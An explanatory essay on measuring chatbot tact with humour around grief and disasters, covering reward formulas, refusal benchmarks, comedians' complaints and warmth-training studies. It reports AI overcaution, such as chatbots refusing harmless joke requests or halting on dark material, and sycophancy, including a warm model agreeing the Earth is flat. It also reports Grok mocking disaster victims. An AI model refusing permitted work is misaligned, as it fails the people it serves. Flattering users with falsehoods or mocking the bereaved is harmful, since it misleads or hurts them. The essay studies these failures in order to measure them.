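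Worked examples make a rule easier to apply. Mu and colleagues gave their judge a few examples with each statement, and revised its instructions by hand until its answers matched their labels more often. Guo and Wolfe tested their rubrics on sample replies that people had labelled as following or breaking the Model Spec, and investigated any disagreements. A developer could illustrate the rule about grief with both messages about the caterer, explaining to the judge why A is better in one context and B in the other. This would probably help with other dry remarks about late arrivals, but the judge might still score a daughter's joke about the price of coffins wrongly.

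Explaining a rule's purpose may help the judge with situations that no example resembles. Telling it that the rule is meant to spare mourners further pain gives it a reason to allow a gentle reply to a mourner's own joke. Some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning helps models follow written rules. In Guo and Wolfe's tests, GPT-5 Thinking complied 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-5 Instant, which answers without the same extended reasoning. The gap was smaller among later models, with 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 84 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant. These figures are for models writing replies, and a model that writes better replies may not be better at judging jokes.

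Reasoning from a rule's purpose can also produce excuses. A judge might argue that a private joke about the Munich disaster causes no pain because the families will never see it. Some people would accept that argument and others would find it appalling. A developer who wants consistent scores should state in the rule whether it covers private jokes.

Experts can check both the rules and the replies, and the clinicians who worked with OpenAI did some of each. Their training is especially useful when a careless answer could endanger someone, but it gives them no special authority on whether a joke about a missing caterer is welcome the day before a funeral. People who have recently buried a parent would be better judges of that, if the developer asks enough of them to find out where they disagree.

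## Balancing restraint against humour, and measuring both errors

A chatbot can avoid every cruel joke by never joking at all. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) suggested using a toxicity classifier as a reward, but warned that this might teach a chatbot to talk only about the weather or other bland topics. They also worried that rewarding a chatbot for users' positive feelings might lead it to discourage people from mentioning anything negative. A chatbot with either habit would be of little use to someone planning a funeral.

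### Two ways to get it wrong

An insensitive reply makes light of something when doing so hurts or demeans someone. Over-restriction is the opposite error, in which the chatbot refuses, turns solemn or changes the subject when a joke or plain talk would have been fitting. It also affects people who want plain information, such as a hospice volunteer who asks how soon a body goes cold and gets a paragraph of condolences instead of an answer.

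Each error needs its own rate:

insensitivity rate = hurtful replies / conversations in which a joke would hurt

over-restriction rate = needlessly solemn or evasive replies / conversations in which humour or plain talk would fit

A single accuracy figure can hide either error. If 95 of 100 test conversations call for a serious reply, a chatbot that is always serious scores 95 per cent while failing every user who wanted a joke.

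Lowering one rate often raises the other because developers have to rely on imperfect estimates of offence. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 chances to joke, of which 900 would be welcome and 100 would hurt someone. The developer sets how high a joke's estimated offence can be before the chatbot holds it back. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might look like this:

| Estimate of offence | Setting | Hurtful jokes told | Welcome jokes lost |
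|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Lenient | 40 of 100 | 135 of 900 |
| Poor | Strict | 10 of 100 | 450 of 900 |
| Better | Strict | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |

With the poor estimate, the stricter setting prevents 30 hurtful jokes but also blocks 315 welcome ones, or about ten for each hurtful joke prevented. Many people would accept that ratio in a chatbot for the bereaved, but fewer would in a tool for comedy writers. The better estimate produces fewer errors of both kinds than the lenient setting, so reducing one doesn't always increase the other.

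### Weights, limits and products

The simplest way to combine humour and offence in a reward is a weighted sum:

reward = humour − λ × offence

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much offence counts. Suppose a joke scores 0.9 for humour and 0.2 for offence, while a plain reply scores 0.5 and 0.01. The joke earns the higher reward when

0.9 − 0.2λ > 0.5 − 0.01λ

which is true as long as λ is below 0.4 / 0.19, or about 2.1.

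The model still jokes when λ is raised past 2.1. With λ at 3, the joke scores 0.3 and the plain reply 0.47. If β, the weight on the drift penalty, is 0.5, the best policy divides the starting model's odds of the joke by only about 1.4. With λ at 10, it divides them by about 20.

A developer could instead set a limit on offence and train the system to give the funniest replies within it. If no reply may score above 0.1, the joke is excluded, however funny it is. If the limit is 0.3, both replies are allowed and the system prefers the joke. A limit is easier to explain to the public than a value of λ, but the number means little unless people know what the score measures. An offence score of 0.2 could mean that everyone would be slightly annoyed or that one person in five would be devastated.

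In practice, the limit often applies to the average harm across replies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, mention an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that treats harm as a cost with a constraint. Methods of this kind typically adjust λ during training, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. With an average limit of 0.1, a policy choosing between these two replies could tell the joke about 47 per cent of the time. An average can also hide terrible replies, since a limit of 0.05 would allow five in every hundred to score 1, the worst possible score, if the other 95 scored zero.

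Yuan and colleagues, at OpenAI, multiply the scores instead:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. If we use humour for h and 1 minus offence for s, the joke scores 0.72 and the plain reply about 0.50. The joke would score higher than the plain reply until its offence score reached 0.45. A reply with an offence score of 1 would get no reward, however funny it was.

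With multiplication, a refusal that helps nobody (h = 0) scores zero, the same as the worst violation, so training would not favour the refusal. Yuan and colleagues' scoring reduces this problem by also giving credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a useful alternative.

### Two jokes with the same scores

All these formulas can fail when the classifiers give different jokes the same scores. In the cancelled caterer example, reply A remarks on the caterer's "remarkable sense of timing", and reply C suggests that the caterer had met the dead man. Both jokes use clean language, so poor classifiers might give each of them 0.9 for humour and 0.2 for offence.

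The weighted sum is then 0.9 − 0.2λ for both A and C, and the product is 0.72 for both. A limit below 0.2 excludes both, and a higher one allows both. Any other formula F that uses only these two scores must also give A and C the same reward, F(0.9, 0.2), so no choice of λ or limit can encourage the kind joke and discourage the insult.

The developer needs a signal that distinguishes kind jokes from cruel ones, such as a judge model that reads the conversation and checks whom the joke is about. Before weeks of adjusting λ, it would be sensible to collect pairs of kind and cruel jokes and check whether their scores differ.

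### From refusing to helping safely

Researchers have measured over-restriction mostly by counting refusals of harmless requests. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to stop a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well just by answering everything. The test can detect a model that refuses safe requests because of alarming words, but a chatbot could answer all 250 safe prompts and still lecture a mourner who makes a joke.

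More recent work tries to avoid the choice between full compliance and refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI's version, safe completion, uses the product of helpfulness and safety as a reward. Before training with this reward, the model learns from examples of direct answers, partial answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest something else.

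Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completion and the other with the older method of rewarding correct refusals, then had people compare them on requests related to illegal activity. Separately, reviewers compared o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion.

| Comparison | Replies judged safe | More helpful reply |
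|---|---|---|
| Refusal training / safe completion | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The first row is better evidence for the method, because o3 and GPT-5 also differ in many other ways. In that first comparison, safe completion also reduced by a third the share of replies that reviewers called clearly unsafe. But in automated tests of the two similar models, it did slightly worse on safety when users openly sought help with crime, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly less serious.

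The same approach could apply to jokes. If a user asks for a vulgar post about Manchester United, the chatbot could mock the team's defending and leave out the Munich air crash. The user would still get a rude joke, but it wouldn't hurt the families of those who died.

But these results don't show how well that would work. The automated tests covered crime, erotic content, hate speech and private information. The human reviewers considered only illegal activity, and they had to rate safety strictly by the risk of enabling harm. They could therefore have rated a joke about the Munich dead as perfectly safe, since it doesn't help anyone do anything dangerous.

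### What comedians said about moderation

Comedians have good reason to notice when a dialogue system restricts humour too much. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and the other ten online. Each spent about 45 minutes writing comedy with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

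Most of the comedians were unimpressed. One compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The average score was 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creativity, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

Several participants said that moderation suppressed the viewpoints of minorities. One woman asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about fostering a respectful environment. Another participant said the chatbot avoided writing about an Asian woman but had written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A third couldn't get it to work with terms such as "white supremacy" and thought people of colour would have this problem more often because they are more likely to want to discuss such subjects. These refusals may have been meant to protect minorities, but they made the tool less useful to them. Toxicity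 classifiers are biased against text about minorities, which could have a similar effect.

Another comedian, who writes dark material, said the chatbot seemed to think they were suicidal and "just stopped giving me anything". The chatbot was right to consider that possibility, but asking would have been better than stopping.

The study had few participants, and the models date from 2023. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that choosing comedians who already used AI probably biased the results. They expected this to make the ratings more favourable, which makes the complaints harder to dismiss. The examples of the Asian woman and the white man came from informal attempts by different people, so they illustrate unequal treatment without measuring it.

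Some of the comedians argued that writers can moderate their own work. A comedian may write ten offensive lines, throw away nine and soften the last before anyone hears it, so filtering the first draft interferes with the process. This is a good argument for allowing more in a private writing tool, but a much weaker one for a chatbot like Grok that posts directly to a social network, where the public reads the first draft.

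Mirowski and colleagues propose aligning models with the values of particular communities instead of a single worldwide standard. This would help the woman who wanted jokes about Asian women from an Asian woman's perspective. But some football supporters have long chanted about other clubs' disasters, and a chatbot aligned with them would learn those chants. A community can reasonably set the rules for jokes about itself, but it has less right to set them for jokes about other people.

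### Swapping the teller and the target

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested the comedians' complaint more systematically. They wrote 80 requests for jokes, half hostile and half described as harmless, with blanks for the identities of the person telling the joke and the person it was about. They filled the blanks with pairs from 33 identities, then swapped each pair. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each of five models had refused.

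If RR(A→B) is the share of requests a model refuses when a person from group A jokes about group B, the gap is:

gap = | RR(A→B) − RR(B→A) |

The table shows some of the pairs with the largest gaps, in percentage points. In every row, models refused more often when the first person was joking about the second.

| Teller → target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
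|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy → poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied → physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Straight → gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Male → female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| White → Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

The models were generally more protective of groups with less power, but unevenly. Claude's gap was four times as large for wealth as for race, a difference that a developer would probably find hard to justify as a deliberate policy.

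Grok's small gaps in refusal rates don't necessarily show that it is fair, because a model has a gap of zero whether it writes every cruel joke or refuses every joke. Evaluations should therefore report the refusal rates alongside the gap.

The largest gap, 67.5 points, is also some evidence of over-restriction. It amounts to 54 of the 80 requests. Even if Claude had refused all 40 hostile requests in one direction and none in the other, that would account for only 40 of the 54, so it must have refused at least 14 of the 40 supposedly harmless jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one. Some of those refusals may have been justified. One template asks for a "harmless observation" about the target's spending habits, and a rich person's remark about a poor person's spending could easily be unkind.

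Another part of the study used jokes that didn't mention anyone's identity, and swapped the speaker and listener while keeping the joke the same. When an able-bodied person told a joke to a physically disabled person, the models labelled the speaker's intention malicious 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 21.4 per cent when the disabled person told it to the able-bodied person.

The speaker's and listener's identities also affected the models' judgments when the joke was about a different group. The models judged a white person malicious 73.1 per cent of the time for telling a Black person a joke about Chinese people, but judged a Black person malicious 44.3 per cent of the time for telling a white person the same joke. The joke seems equally harmful to Chinese people in both cases. The models could have answered that they were uncertain, but rarely did.

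All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The short, artificial requests also leave out much of what people use to judge a real joke, such as how well the speakers know each other. When Kim and colleagues added the speakers' relationships in a third experiment, the models were most lenient towards jokes between friends.

### Equal treatment or extra protection

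Kim and colleagues' results look like a fault to people who believe a chatbot should treat every group alike. One practical argument for equal treatment is that a chatbot usually can't check who a user is. If a chatbot tells poor users jokes that it refuses to tell rich users, anyone can get the jokes by claiming to be poor. Kim and colleagues also argue that giving some speakers extra latitude stereotypes them as weak, and that treating others with suspicion penalises them for who they are rather than what they asked.

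The case for extra protection is that the same joke harms some groups more than others. A disabled person may hear several jokes about their body in a week, while most able-bodied people seldom hear one. In experiments described earlier, jokes made prejudice against Muslims and gay men seem more acceptable, but jokes about terrorists had no such effect. On this view, identical refusal rates would be unfair because they would ignore this difference in harm.

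Kim and colleagues take a position between these. They think a model should refuse malicious jokes by gay people about straight people and by straight people about gay people, and should stop blocking harmless jokes just because they name a group. But they don't want models to ignore who tells a joke, since its meaning depends on the speaker, the listener and their relationship.

Satire is the hardest case for a rule against malice towards both the powerful and the powerless. Many comedians think it is fine to be savage about the powerful, and the rule could forbid a vicious joke about a billionaire who has just sacked a thousand people. It helps to consider what the target has done. The billionaire chose to sack people, whereas a poor person's cheap clothes are hardly a fair target. A chatbot can make this distinction without ranking whole groups by privilege.

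A ranking of groups would also have missed the victims of Grok's football posts. The 33 identities did not include bereaved people or disaster survivors, so a chatbot could treat all 33 as they deserve and still mock the people who died at Hillsborough.

### What training for warmth can cost

A developer might try to reduce insensitive replies by training a chatbot to be warmer in general. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026; first released in 2025) found that such training can make a chatbot less accurate.

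Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using a reward, and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average, by 11 points when users stated a false belief, and by 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

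A chatbot needs to be accurate as well as kind. Suppose a woman writes that her father would still be alive if she had called the doctor a day earlier, but in fact nothing could have saved him. Agreeing with her, however gently, would be much crueller than making a clumsy joke.

To check whether warmth itself was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

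Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that explanation. They trained smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, including a version that kept the original replies instead of rewriting them in either style. Models trained on this version often did as badly as those trained on the warm one. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the decline to training on casual conversations that differ from the test questions.

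Both groups may be partly right. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their models were smaller than those in the cold-style experiment, so any training may have affected them more. Their results show that not every loss of accuracy is due to warmth, but they don't explain why warm models in the other study did consistently worse than cold ones trained on the same conversations.

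A more promising idea is to be warm only when it helps. Shi and colleagues also trained models on 4,803 examples with a direct tone for maths, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. Accuracy mostly held up better than after training on the casual conversations. But these examples came from the same kinds of material as the test questions, which gave this training an advantage. The Llama model still went along with users more than 90 per cent of the time on a test of sycophancy.

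Choosing the tone by subject can also reduce sympathy where people need it. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama this way on the casual conversations, its empathy score on a counselling test fell from 3.47 to 3.36. Training with only warm replies raised it to 4.28.

Warmth training may also make models less safe. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that it made models easier to trick into harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such effect on a standard test. Cheung and Yang suggest training on conversations in which a disagreeable user gets a warm, calming reply. That seems a sensible way to teach a chatbot to be kind to people even when it doesn't agree with them.

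These experiments show that a developer who makes a chatbot warmer should retest its accuracy, especially with users who sound upset. None of the experiments included jokes, so they don't show whether a warmer chatbot would make fewer insensitive ones.

### What the newer tests leave out

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure part of what a tactful chatbot needs. CounselBench, for example, assesses replies to people seeking counselling. EmoFact, a test by Shi and colleagues, puts factual questions into sad, angry, happy or desperate messages and checks whether the answers remain correct.

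| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (2023) | Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous | The tone of the answers |
| Yuan and colleagues (2025) | Safety and helpfulness on sensitive ChatGPT requests | Jokes and grief |
| CounselBench (2026) | Empathy in counselling replies | Whether a joke would have been welcome |
| EmoFact (2026) | Accuracy when the user is emotional | Whether a correct answer was also kind |
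| Kim and colleagues (2026) | Unequal treatment of groups in jokes | Bereavement, real disasters and long conversations |

A chatbot could do well on all five and still mishandle the case of the cancelled caterer. The same is true of OpenAI's tests with users in distress, which left out ordinary grief.

Automatic measures of tone may also score insensitive jokes too highly. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth by looking for language that people use more with friends and mentors than with strangers and examiners. They checked that human raters agreed with the measure, and it worked for their purpose. But friends also insult each other, so a familiar, teasing joke about somebody's dead father might score as warmer than a polite condolence.

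### Pairs, long conversations and the right judges

Testers could fill the gap by giving chatbots pairs of conversations that differ only in a fact that should change the reply. The two messages about the caterer could form such a pair if they were identical except for the user's joke. A good chatbot would answer the joke lightly and the worried message seriously.

The tester should give credit only when both replies in a pair are suitable. A chatbot that always offers formal condolences gets half of the individual replies right but none of the pairs. One that chooses at random between a light and a formal reply gets about a quarter of the pairs right. Scoring pairs therefore identifies a chatbot that avoids insensitive jokes only by never joking.

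The fact that makes a joke insensitive may also appear much earlier in the conversation. A tester could write a conversation in which a user mentions that her sister died in a plane crash, changes the subject, and asks for a joke about airports 5, 20 or 60 messages later. A second version would leave out the crash. Comparing the replies would show whether the chatbot still takes the death into account and whether it can joke about airports at all. In 2020, Roller and colleagues complained that chatbots had a "goldfish memory" because they considered only the last few messages. Current models can read far more, but they may still fail to connect an early message with a later request.

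Long conversations can also reveal over-restriction. If the woman starts joking about her sister's terrible holiday photos, a chatbot that stays solemn for the next 50 messages because of the death is not adjusting to what she has said since.

People who have lost someone, or who belong to the group a joke is about, should judge at least some of the replies. They should see suitable jokes and needlessly solemn replies as well as cruel jokes, or the test will measure only one of the two errors. Raters disagree about humour, so the results should include the spread of their ratings as well as the average. Comedians would be useful for judging when a system is too restrained, though they may underestimate how much a joke hurts someone in mourning.

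Asking a recently bereaved person to read hundreds of jokes about death would be insensitive. Testers can limit each person to a few examples, warn them what to expect and pay them in full even if they stop early.

### Disasters the model has never heard of

A model is trained on text collected before a certain date, but people keep talking to it afterwards. A joke about Diogo Jota's driving would have been harmless in June 2025 but horrible after he died in a car crash that July. A model whose training text ended in June would have no information about the crash unless the user or a news search supplied it.

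Better training on tact can't teach a chatbot about a disaster that happens after the training ends. Roller and colleagues suggested connecting chatbots to a regularly updated source of knowledge, and many current chatbots can search the web. A developer could have the chatbot check the news before joking about a named person or place. This would take extra time, and a search in the first minutes after a disaster might find nothing.

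To test this, a developer could list disasters that happened after the model's training text ended and ask the model for a light-hearted post about each place. Each request should be run with and without web search, to separate a lack of information from a lack of tact. The test should also include requests about similar places where nothing has happened, because a chatbot should still be able to joke about a bridge in one city after a bridge collapses in another.

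This test soon goes out of date, because the next model may learn about the same disasters in training. Roller and colleagues argued more generally that a fixed set of questions can't measure how well a chatbot keeps up with current events. Describing an invented disaster in the conversation avoids the problem, but it tests only whether the chatbot uses news it is given, not whether it would have looked for the news itself.

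### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer tries 300 conversations in which a joke would be hurtful, and the chatbot handles all of them well. The true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the chatbot fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A chatbot that fails in 1 per cent of such conversations has a probability of about 0.049, or one in twenty, of passing all 300 tests. If a chatbot passes them all, the developer can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1 per cent by the usual 95 per cent standard, but not lower rates. In a million similar conversations, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 insensitive replies.

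As a rule of thumb, if a system completes n tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

Even these limits assume that the tests are independent. If the 300 conversations are only 30 situations, each worded in ten slightly different ways, and the chatbot always treats the ten wordings alike, the developer has in effect run 30 tests, and the failure rate could be almost 10 per cent. If the judge misses half of the insensitive replies, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2 per cent even after 300 apparently clean independent tests.

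The same calculation applies to over-restriction, so a developer needs a separate set of conversations in which a joke would be welcome. Deliberately difficult conversations are the quickest way to find failures of either kind, but the chatbot's failure rate in them doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use.
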